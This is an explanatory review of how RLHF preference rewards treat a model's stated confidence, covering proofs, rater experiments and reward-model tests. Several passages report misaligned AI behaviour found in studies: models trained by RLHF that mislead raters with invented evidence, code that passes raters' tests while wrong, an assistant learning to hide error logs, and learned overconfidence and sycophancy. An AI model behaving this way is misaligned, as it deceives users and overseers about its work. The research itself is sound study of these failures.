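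Zhao and colleagues prove a much more general result, treating a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which request. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for any pretrained model and any training method there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the most preferred model, because they don't record how much better one answer is than another. Both theorems concern the worst case and don't show how often it occurs. For stated confidence, though, the three versions above show that comparisons can fail in a very ordinary case.

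Zhao and colleagues also tested for the effect. They took two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human rater would. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Backtracking helps a model catch mistakes, but it only adds length when there are none. Hedging has a similar disadvantage when the answer is right. The judge was a language model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people.

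One remedy is to ask raters how much better or worse one option is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a small number of such ratings keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number of ratings needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. In the example, a rater would have to say that "100%" was slightly better when the answer was right and much worse when it was wrong.

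### How noisy choices can reveal amounts

Real raters aren't perfectly consistent, and this can help a reward model learn how much better one answer is than another. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose more consistently when the difference between two answers is larger. Suppose raters learn whether an answer is right and judge its quality as the negative of its Brier penalty. They then prefer a stated confidence of 100% to one of 70% in 52.2% of pairs when the answer is right, and in 37.5% when it is wrong. The log-odds are 0.09 and −0.51, which are the differences in Brier score.

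The fitted reward reproduces the raters' choice probabilities if some set of rewards can do so, as Pukdee and colleagues proved. If the reward model can also tell right answers from wrong ones, it therefore learns

R₁(c) = S(c, 1) + a constant and R₀(c) = S(c, 0) + a constant,

where S is the scoring rule that the raters were in effect using. The two constants may differ, for example if raters never compared right answers with wrong ones. That wouldn't matter for stated confidence, because neither constant depends on c. More consistent raters would multiply both functions by the same positive number, which doesn't move the peak either. So if S is strictly proper, the preference reward is strictly proper too.

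This result depends on the raters' noise having the right form. Zhao and colleagues doubt that it does, noting that in most cases nobody can verify the assumed form and that noise may not track the strength of a preference consistently. Suppose raters respond twice as strongly to differences between right answers as to the same differences between wrong ones. The learned reward is then −2(1 − c)² for right answers and −c² for wrong ones, and a model that is 70% confident maximizes its expected reward by reporting 82%.

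Raters' noise can also follow a consistent formula other than Bradley–Terry's. Zhao and colleagues consider raters who choose each answer with probability proportional to its utility, so that they choose an answer worth twice as much as the other two times in three. A Bradley–Terry fit to their choices recovers the logarithm of the utility. If the utility is one minus the Brier penalty, the expected fitted reward for a 70% belief is highest at a stated confidence of 62%. The fit therefore turns the raters' proper scoring rule into an improper one. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with this kind of noise, training can still fall far short of the best model, even though the comparisons carry more information than error-free ones.

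Sometimes no set of rewards can reproduce the raters' choices. The fit then gives the closest approximation, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data by changing the choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them, while keeping the closest approximation the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned model's predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 points for data that did fit. The learned rewards came close to the same target in both cases. More data brings the fit closer to the best approximation but can't remove the gap between that approximation and the raters' actual choices.

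Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be poorly suited to datasets in which people made the preferred answers by editing the rejected ones. This warning matters here because the obvious way to collect comparisons about confidence is to keep an answer and change only its hedge.

### When the reward model cannot check the answer

A reward model often can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even when the rater can, although the discussion so far has assumed that it can. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences the raters but doesn't appear in the reward model's input. Correctness becomes hidden context when a rater looks up a fact that the reward model hasn't learned.

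Suppose decisive raters check every answer, but the reward model can only put a probability q on an answer being right. In pairs that repeat the same answer with two levels of confidence, the higher level wins exactly when the answer is right, so it wins a share q of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted chance equals this share:

σ(gap) = q, and therefore gap = log(q/(1 − q)).

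The gap is the reward for the higher confidence minus the reward for the lower one. It is positive whenever q is above 1/2, whichever two confidence levels are compared. At q = 0.7 the gap is 0.85, and with the leash strength of 0.1 from the earlier example, training would multiply the odds of the more confident version by about 4,800.

With more than two levels, the fitted rewards can't match the win rate of every pair. With levels of 50%, 70% and 100% again and q = 0.7, the higher level wins 70% of the time in every pair, so an exact fit would need a reward gap of 0.85 between each pair. But the gap from 50% to 100% has to equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit sets each smaller gap at 0.58. The reward model then predicts that the higher level wins 64% of the time between neighbouring levels and 76% of the time between 50% and 100%, and it gives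 100% the highest reward.

A theorem from Siththaranjan and colleagues applies to any number of confidence levels. When all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit with hidden context ranks options by their average chance of winning against the others. This voting rule is known as the Borda count. Maximum confidence wins with probability q against every other level, so it ranks first when q is above 1/2, and minimum confidence ranks first when q is below 1/2. Like the absolute gap, this reward therefore gives a model an incentive to state certainty one way or the other.

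Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that hidden context does no harm when it adds the same kind of noise to every option, because the fitted reward still ranks options by their average utility. But correctness affects some stated confidences more than others. The Brier penalty for "100%" is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, while the penalty for "50%" is the same either way.

The problem is smaller when raters are less decisive. Suppose again that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the Brier score as the measure of quality. At q = 0.7, "100%" beats "70%" only 47.8% of the time, averaged over right and wrong answers, so the reward model scores the honest version higher even though it can't check the answer. If raters respond ten times as strongly to each difference, the two versions almost tie, although such raters pick the more confident of two right answers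 only 71% of the time. If they respond twenty times as strongly, the exaggerated version wins 60% of the time. Clearer instructions and more careful raters could therefore make this reward worse for calibration.

Lottery raters would avoid the problem. A level's average chance of winning would then be a constant plus half its expected score, so the Borda count would rank the levels by expected score and put a report of q first. But this would still reward the language model for matching the reward model's probability q, not for reporting its own belief p. If p were the better estimate, reporting it would earn a lower reward than reporting q.

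Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. An answer whose quality depends heavily on hidden context gets a wide range, and developers can then train a language model using the low end of that range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the range cut the share of prompts on which their reward model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, without making it worse at judging helpfulness. The method could identify "100%" as a risky claim, but it can't replace a proper scoring rule. If the range reflected Brier penalties exactly, judging by the bottom 1% would favor a report of 50% for any answer whose chance of being right lay between 1% and 99%, because 50% has the smallest worst-case penalty.

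### Four conditions for a proper preference reward

A preference reward is strictly proper for stated confidence if four conditions all hold. It can also be strictly proper when some of them fail, because the resulting errors can cancel, but nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss makes them cancel.

1. **Raters learn whether the answer is right.** Otherwise they can't treat the same confidence differently in a right answer and a wrong one. How often real raters can check answers is an empirical matter.
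2. **Raters weigh confidence by a proper amount.** At every level of confidence, a small increase must count against a wrong answer and in favour of a right one in the ratio derived earlier, which is nine to one at 90%.
3. **Fitting preserves those amounts.** Raters must choose more consistently when the difference is larger, in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes and to the same degree for right and wrong answers. The reward model must also be able to tell right answers from wrong ones.
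4. **Nothing else pays for confidence.** If raters also like an assured tone for its own sake, approval adds a second payment that rises with stated confidence, and the best report moves above the model's belief.

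## What human raters reward

A reward model imitates people's choices, so it will favour honest confidence only if those choices do. Experiments mostly support the claim that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge until they find out otherwise, which is narrower than the usual worry that people simply like certainty. Someone comparing two chatbot answers often doesn't find out whether the confidence was justified.

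### Hedges in preference datasets

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for hedges and for strengtheners, which are phrases such as "I'm certain" that raise stated confidence. Two datasets came from OpenAI (answers written with web search, and summaries) and one from Anthropic (helpful and harmless dialogue). The fourth was a synthetic set of answers to instructions.

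| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences are small but statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. So they showed a slight bias against hedging but no preference for emphatic certainty over plain statements.

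A slight bias against hedges can grow in training. Assuming no pair had a hedge on both sides, hedged texts won about 47% of their comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model. With the KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 used earlier, this gap cuts the odds of a hedge to about a third of their value before training. Zhou and colleagues found a shift in this direction among the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models they tested. The base models used more hedges than strengtheners, and the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse.

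But raters may have rejected hedged texts because they were worse, since people and models both hedge when they don't know. In another test, the researchers gave nine models four-option exam questions, mostly with instructions to express their certainty. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges 32%. A rater who ignored tone, picked the right answer when only one was right, and otherwise chose at random would prefer a strengthened answer to a hedged one 60% of the time, a wider margin than the datasets show. Exam questions aren't summaries or dialogues, so this doesn't explain the bias away, but differences in quality could easily produce it.

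An average bias against hedges wouldn't make the reward improper either. A strictly proper reward gives a higher score to the more confident version of a right answer and to the less confident version of a wrong one. If most answers in a dataset were right, raters who followed this rule could reject more hedges than they accepted. The audit doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so we can't use it to check whether raters treat hedges differently in right and wrong answers.

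### A trivia game

Zhou and colleagues also tested what people do when an assistant hedges. Participants played a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, which named the capitals of countries. The researchers picked the hardest capitals from a trivia website so that players would have to go by Marvin's phrasing rather than their own knowledge. For each question, the player either relied on Marvin or chose to look up the answer later.

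In the control version, 25 people saw 106 questions with only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's". They relied on nearly 90% of both the strengthened openings and the plain ones, such as "The answer is", but looked up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones. A plain answer therefore sounds about as confident as a strengthened one. The datasets show no bias towards strengtheners, but this is less reassuring given that raters who pick plain answers over hedged ones are still picking confident answers.

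Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each. They saw Marvin's full answers and learned the outcome of their decision after every round. Players gained 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 point for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would have finished with 0 points.

One group played with a calibrated Marvin, which used strengtheners on right answers and hedges on wrong ones. These players relied on 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and nearly 1% after 20 rounds. Over the whole game, 97% of their decisions were correct.

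Another group played with an overconfident Marvin, which used strengtheners on five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the last 30. In the first 20 rounds, players relied on 81% of the strengthened answers, though only 66% of those were right. The researchers call this overreliance, but relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right still earns 0.32 points on average, more than looking it up. The later rounds are better evidence of harm, because accuracy rose only from 76% to 86% once Marvin was calibrated. These players also relied on more of the hedged answers than players in the control version did (9% against 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

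Early underconfidence did no such lasting damage. When Marvin hedged on five right answers in the first 20 rounds, accuracy was 66% in those rounds and 98% afterwards. These percentages are rough because the groups were small and all American, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth of players.

The players learned to use hedges very well, but they would not necessarily have rewarded them. By the end, the calibrated group acted on almost every strengthened answer and almost no hedged one. If Marvin had earned a point whenever one of these players relied on it, it would have earned more by sounding certain every time. Honesty would have been the better strategy only if players had also given Marvin credit afterwards for hedging on answers that turned out to be wrong. They could have done so here because they saw the outcome. In ordinary preference training, a rater picks an answer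 and moves on to the next pair, with no later chance to give that credit.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Long before chatbots, the psychologists Price and Stone had students compare fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's description of the study. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic.

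People quickly drop the heuristic when an adviser makes a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's account, people at first believed the confident witness more, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid sign of being right until they get evidence about how well someone's confidence tracks the truth, and then rely on that evidence.

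Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. Depending on the group, the adviser was about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong on each of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time. Confidence helped the accurate adviser, but participants gave low credibility ratings to the confident adviser who was repeatedly wrong.

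In a second experiment, people either could not get feedback on the adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers were now more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the adviser's track record when the adviser was more confident. Raters who behave the same way will check confident answers least, which is a problem for preference training because checking would expose confident mistakes.

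Other experiments suggest that people mind an adviser who seems unsure more than they mind uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom were predicting sports results. Participants rated advisers worse if they began with "I am not sure, but". Other advisers gave the Chicago Cubs a 57% chance of winning, called them "more likely" to win, or gave a range of points. Participants rated this advice at least as highly as certain advice. Given a direct choice between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

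The effect extends to whether people follow advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned money for accurate predictions. Each made a forecast and then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a range such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. This held for wide and narrow ranges, for good and poor advice, and whether or not people could see the adviser's record.

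If raters behave like this, a language model could state honest numbers without losing much approval, as long as its wording didn't sound unsure. But most of these participants were predicting the results of games, which everyone knows are uncertain. A question about a capital city has a settled answer, and a rater may read "60% sure" as a sign that the model hasn't learned it. Consistent with this, Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but that this pattern disappears when the situation itself is highly certain.

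Economic models give reason to doubt that feedback alone would make advisers honest. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants to seem well informed to people who see both the report and the outcome. The expert typically still doesn't want to report truthfully, because a reputation for accuracy doesn't reward reports in the same way as a proper scoring rule. In a related model by Backus and Little (2018), checking the facts afterwards is never enough to make an expert say "I don't know", since incompetent experts are more likely to lack an answer. Their results are more hopeful when the model accounts for how hard the problem is. A rater may likewise need to know that a question was hard before a hedge looks like good judgement.

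### Hedged answers from language models

Studies find that hedging by AI systems helps users but makes them less inclined to accept the answer. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a language model answered search questions. When the model hedged in the first person, users gave more accurate answers themselves, but had less confidence in the model's answer and were less willing to act on it.

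In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which 36 of the AI partner's turns were wrong added hedges to those turns and no others. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed (79% and 74%). When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 fell on correct turns. Acceptance seemed to fall by 16 percentage points on the mistakes it flagged and by 18 on all correct turns, but neither change was statistically significant.

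Hedging wrong answers lowered their acceptance by 25 points, which is what a user would want. But acceptance would be a bad reward, because a proper reward must give a wrong answer a higher score when it is hedged. A developer who trained the AI on acceptance would teach it to leave out these hedges.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Raters often judge answers they don't have time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF changes what such raters approve. They used RLHF to train small open models either to write programs or to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. People judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, before and after the training. They had three minutes for an answer about a passage and ten for a program, which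 they could run and test.

For the passage questions, one reward model was trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the reward was given for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judged correct.

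| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers. When the reward was learned from similar arguments, raters judged those answers less accurately than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' tests.

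Wen and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations. Raters spent at least as much time on the trained models' output, and between 71% and 90% of individual raters got worse, depending on the setting. The problem lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself, because models trained on true correctness improved at the tasks and misled raters far less often.

The experiment is limited as evidence about stated confidence because the models argued for their answers but didn't have to say how sure they were. However, Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. The experiment also used 7-billion-parameter models and gave raters tight deadlines, and raters with more time might have caught more mistakes.

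The raters also had to state their own confidence, and their pay didn't encourage honesty. When they judged programs, a correct judgement earned $9 at 100% confidence or $4 at 75%, and a wrong one earned $1 or $2. Answering 50% earned $2 either way. A rater with no idea could expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by saying 75% and only $2 by answering 50%. The researchers wanted to discourage answers of 50%. They warn that the payment scheme isn't a proper scoring rule and that the answers shouldn't be treated as true probabilities.

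### What a rater who cannot see the truth rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters who see only part of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and choose between options by expected value, with Bradley–Terry noise. They prove that ordinary RLHF then learns how good an outcome looks to the raters instead of how good it is.

Let J be a model's true average value and J_obs the average value that raters believe it has. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate outcomes, counting zero where they don't, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

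J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

If one model is truly best, another looks best to the raters, and neither is best in both senses, then the second has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first. The left side is therefore larger for the second model. The right side must be larger too, so raters overestimate the second model more than the first, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation, because the model looks better by misleading people, and the second overjustification, because the model gives up real value to make a good impression. The theorem also assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see.

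In their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide error messages. If the rater is too suspicious of a short log, RLHF teaches the assistant to print long logs that nobody wants.

The theorem applies readily to stated confidence. Suppose a rater can't check an answer, takes the stated confidence c at face value, and judges the answer by the Brier score the rater expects it to get. That expected score is

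−c(1 − c).

This is the curve G(c) from the account of scoring rules. A trusting rater using any other proper rule also gives a reward of G(c), with G set by that rule. G is convex, so it is highest at one of its ends, and this rater rewards certainty most. The table shows the case where a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| | Model says 70% | Model says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Score the rater expects | −0.21 | 0 |
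| True average score | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Average overestimate | 0.084 | 0.30 |
| Average underestimate | 0.084 | 0 |

Under Lang and colleagues' definitions, claiming certainty here is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. The rater uses a strictly proper scoring rule and does not prefer confident language, but the rater's trust is enough to cause the problem. The witness experiments found such trust in people who had no evidence about calibration.

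A sceptical rater might ignore the stated confidence and judge that the answer has, say, a 60% chance of being right. The rater then expects the best Brier score when the model says 60%, so the model learns to repeat the rater's estimate. This could still be useful if the rater's estimates were good, but with either rater the model gets no reward for its own knowledge of which answers are right.

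The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would then equal J, though they call this case unrealistic. Players of the trivia game came fairly close to it after 20 rounds with a calibrated Marvin. But in preference training, the reward model still reflects what raters believed when they made their choices, while the language model keeps changing.

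They also propose modelling what raters believe and correcting for it. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. Their other suggestions include letting raters question the model and combining partial checks that take little effort with a few full checks that take much more.

### Whether ratings express stable preferences

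All of this assumes that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many don't, at least on questions about values. They searched PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

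Purely random noise in the ratings would do little harm to calibration. If the raters from the earlier example who follow the Bradley–Terry model and the Brier score made half of their choices by coin toss, the fitted reward for saying 100% instead of 70% would fall from 0.09 to 0.045 for a right answer, and the penalty for a wrong one would fall from 0.51 to 0.25. Because both fall by about half, the best confidence to report hardly changes.

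Ghafouri and colleagues also find that inconsistent raters lean in one direction, which is more serious than random inconsistency. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If hurried or indifferent raters leaned towards confident answers in the same way, collecting more ratings wouldn't cancel the error. Nobody has shown that they do, and this study covers scores for single items and doesn't look at hedging. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

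*JudgmentBench* (2026) gives some support for that last point. The researchers produced answers of known quality to legal tasks and had people either compare them or score them against an expert's list of criteria. Comparisons recovered the true order better and took less time. Length was associated with about 66% of the advantage that better answers had over chance. This could reflect a bias towards long answers, but careful legal work often needs more words, so length may partly indicate quality, as confidence does when the writer knows the subject.

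## Reward models that favour high stated confidence, and attempts to correct them

The raters in the preference datasets rejected hedged texts only slightly more often than other texts. Many reward models favour confident answers much more strongly than the raters did, mostly regardless of whether the answers are good or bad. Researchers have tried several corrections, which usually lower the calibration error, but none makes the reward a strictly proper scoring rule.

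### How reward models score confident answers

The trivia-game study also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, trained on the four datasets the study had searched for hedges. The model scored questions about capital cities paired with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

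Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 5.9 means that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. The real raters' preference was much weaker. The test may explain some of the difference, because replies that stop before naming a city look unlike ordinary answers. The reward model also scored plain openings much higher than strengthened ones, although players of the trivia game relied on the two about equally often. It seems to penalise any comment on confidence, and hedges most of all.

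*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested numerical confidence instead. It used RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The researchers added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached random confidence scores to the answers. They compared each answer with a high score (7 to 10) against the same answer with a low score (0 to 3). The table shows how often four of the reward models preferred each version.

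| Reward model | Better answers (high to low) | Worse answers (high to low) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 2,908 to 76 | 2,785 to 177 |
| ArmoRM | 2,884 to 89 | 2,598 to 374 |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 1,780 to 1,205 | 1,755 to 1,222 |
| UltraRM | 1,610 to 1,289 | 1,615 to 1,301 |

All 15 models in the study preferred high scores in both columns. (Tulu 2 DPO is a language model trained with DPO that can also serve as a reward model.) The scores could outweigh the quality of the answer. ArmoRM preferred the worse answer in 8% of the original pairs, but in 59% when the worse answer had a high score and the better one had a low score.

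Only the right-hand column is evidence of a problem, since a proper reward should favour high confidence in right answers. Even in that column, a worse answer isn't always wrong. The paper's example of a worse answer is a short, accurate description of how to detail a car. A reward model that prefers "Confidence: 9" to "Confidence: 2" after that answer hasn't made a mistake.

The instruction to state confidence also affects these preferences. When the researchers removed it and left only the scores, ArmoRM's preference for high scores on worse answers shrank to 1,510 against 1,358. StableLM 2, another model trained with DPO, now preferred low scores on both kinds of answer.

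In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions with known answers, which avoided the problem that a worse answer isn't always wrong. They tested four recent reward models, three from the company Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI, along with the older OpenAssistant model. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and "The answer is" in front of others.

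The reward models ranked the right answer above a wrong one less often when the right answer was hedged. The drop averaged 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The OpenAssistant model therefore had the smallest bias when scoring whole answers, despite its very large gap between plain and hedged openings.

The clearest test compares a confident and a hedged version of the same wrong answer. A proper reward should favour the hedged one. Skywork's Llama-based model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored the hedged version higher on only 2.4% of MMLU questions. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

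Whether the Skywork model knew the answer also made almost no difference. It scored the direct version of the right answer higher 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions it could answer, and 98.6% on those it couldn't. A reward like this rises with stated confidence whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot be a strictly proper scoring rule.

### Whether the language model picks up the bias

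A reward model's bias matters only if training passes it on to the language model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* compared two open models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. On six sets of questions, the earlier versions' stated confidence varied more, while the later versions mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

The researchers then ran PPO themselves, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and using 20,480 prompts. In one run, none of the added instructions asked for confidence. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it, and the unmodified reward model scored the whole reply, including the stated confidence.

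The paper reports accuracy and ECE but not average confidence. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. These are the upper limits for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Questions | Before PPO | PPO without confidence prompts | PPO with confidence prompts |
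|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| SciQ (school science) | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Object counting | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional exams | 91% | 91% | 100% |

With confidence prompts, the model apparently learned to state a confidence of 10 out of 10 almost every time. Its AUROC, between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six sets, supports this reading. Without the prompts, stated confidence barely changed, probably because the reward model rarely received responses that stated any.

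The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. When training included no confidence prompts, ECE fell in 13 of 24 comparisons across both models and two ways of prompting, often because accuracy improved while confidence stayed high. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, for instance, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. When training included confidence prompts, ECE rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons.

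Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a case where the reward model's bias did not carry over to the model it was used to train. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with the same Skywork reward model that had strongly preferred direct answers. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores several answers to each prompt against one another. Llama's stated confidence and accuracy both stayed where they had started.

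They then subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

reward − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100), with λ set to 4 or 8.

Answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which blocking one way of raising the reward pushes the model towards another. Hedges may have been easy to cut, since at λ = 8 dropping a nine-token hedge raises the reward by 0.72 points, before counting anything the reward model adds for directness.

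In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers suggested by a user, with a bonus for words such as "definitely". On 1,000 MMLU questions, the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, against 0.097 for the original model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Before training, the model had a strong tendency to correct the user, and 750 steps may not have been enough to overcome it. Sahoo calculated ECE from token probabilities, so the model's wording could have become much more emphatic without affecting the result.

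### Retraining the reward model

The first repair in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* is called PPO-M, for PPO with calibrated reward modelling. It starts from a finished reward model and a set of answer pairs in which raters chose one answer and rejected the other. Each answer appears twice, once with a random high score and once with a random low one. Further training then minimises

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

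where R is the reward. The first term teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers, and the second to prefer low confidence on rejected ones. Nobody has to collect new labels. The researchers drew on 12 public datasets and, where they had quality scores, kept only pairs with a large difference in quality.

Before retraining, the Llama reward model preferred the high confidence score on 97% of RewardBench's better answers and 94% of its worse ones. After retraining, it did so on 64% and 38%. It remained almost as good at ranking answers without confidence scores.

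The paper doesn't analyse PPO-M as a scoring rule, but the earlier result about decisive raters applies to it directly. If the reward model gives an answer a chance q of being a chosen one, the loss is again smallest when

R(high) − R(low) = log(q/(1 − q)).

This gap is the same whether the pair is 7 against 3 or 10 against 0, so the ideal reward model gives one reward to scores from 7 to 10 and another to scores from 0 to 3. The training data contain no pairs of two high scores. They also contain no scores from 4 to 6, so the rewards for those scores depend on how the network generalises.

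At best, PPO-M works like the zero-one rule, which only checks whether a forecast is above or below 50%. A language model that thinks its answer has a 70% chance of being right gains nothing by stating a confidence of 7 instead of 10. Whether it should state high or low confidence also depends on whether raters would prefer the answer, and the better of two wrong answers counts as preferred. Filtering out close pairs makes this less common but can't rule it out.

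### Adjusting the reward during training

The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, scores what is left, and then adds a bonus or penalty:

reward = r + w(r − Δ)(s − 0.5).

Here r is the score without the confidence, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2 in the main experiments. Δ is a running average of recent scores. After each batch, the algorithm moves Δ a tenth of the way towards the batch's average. Confidence above 50% therefore raises the reward for better-than-average answers and lowers it for worse ones.

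The paper doesn't analyse the formula as a scoring rule, but for any given answer the reward is linear in s, with slope w(r − Δ), so it is highest at one end of the confidence scale. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting 100% confidence when its estimate of the answer's score is above Δ, and 0% when the estimate is below Δ.

Suppose right answers score 3, wrong ones score 1, and Δ is 2. With w = 2, the rewards are as follows.

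| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average at a 70% chance of being right | Average at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.32 | 1.84 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.56 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.80 | 1.60 |

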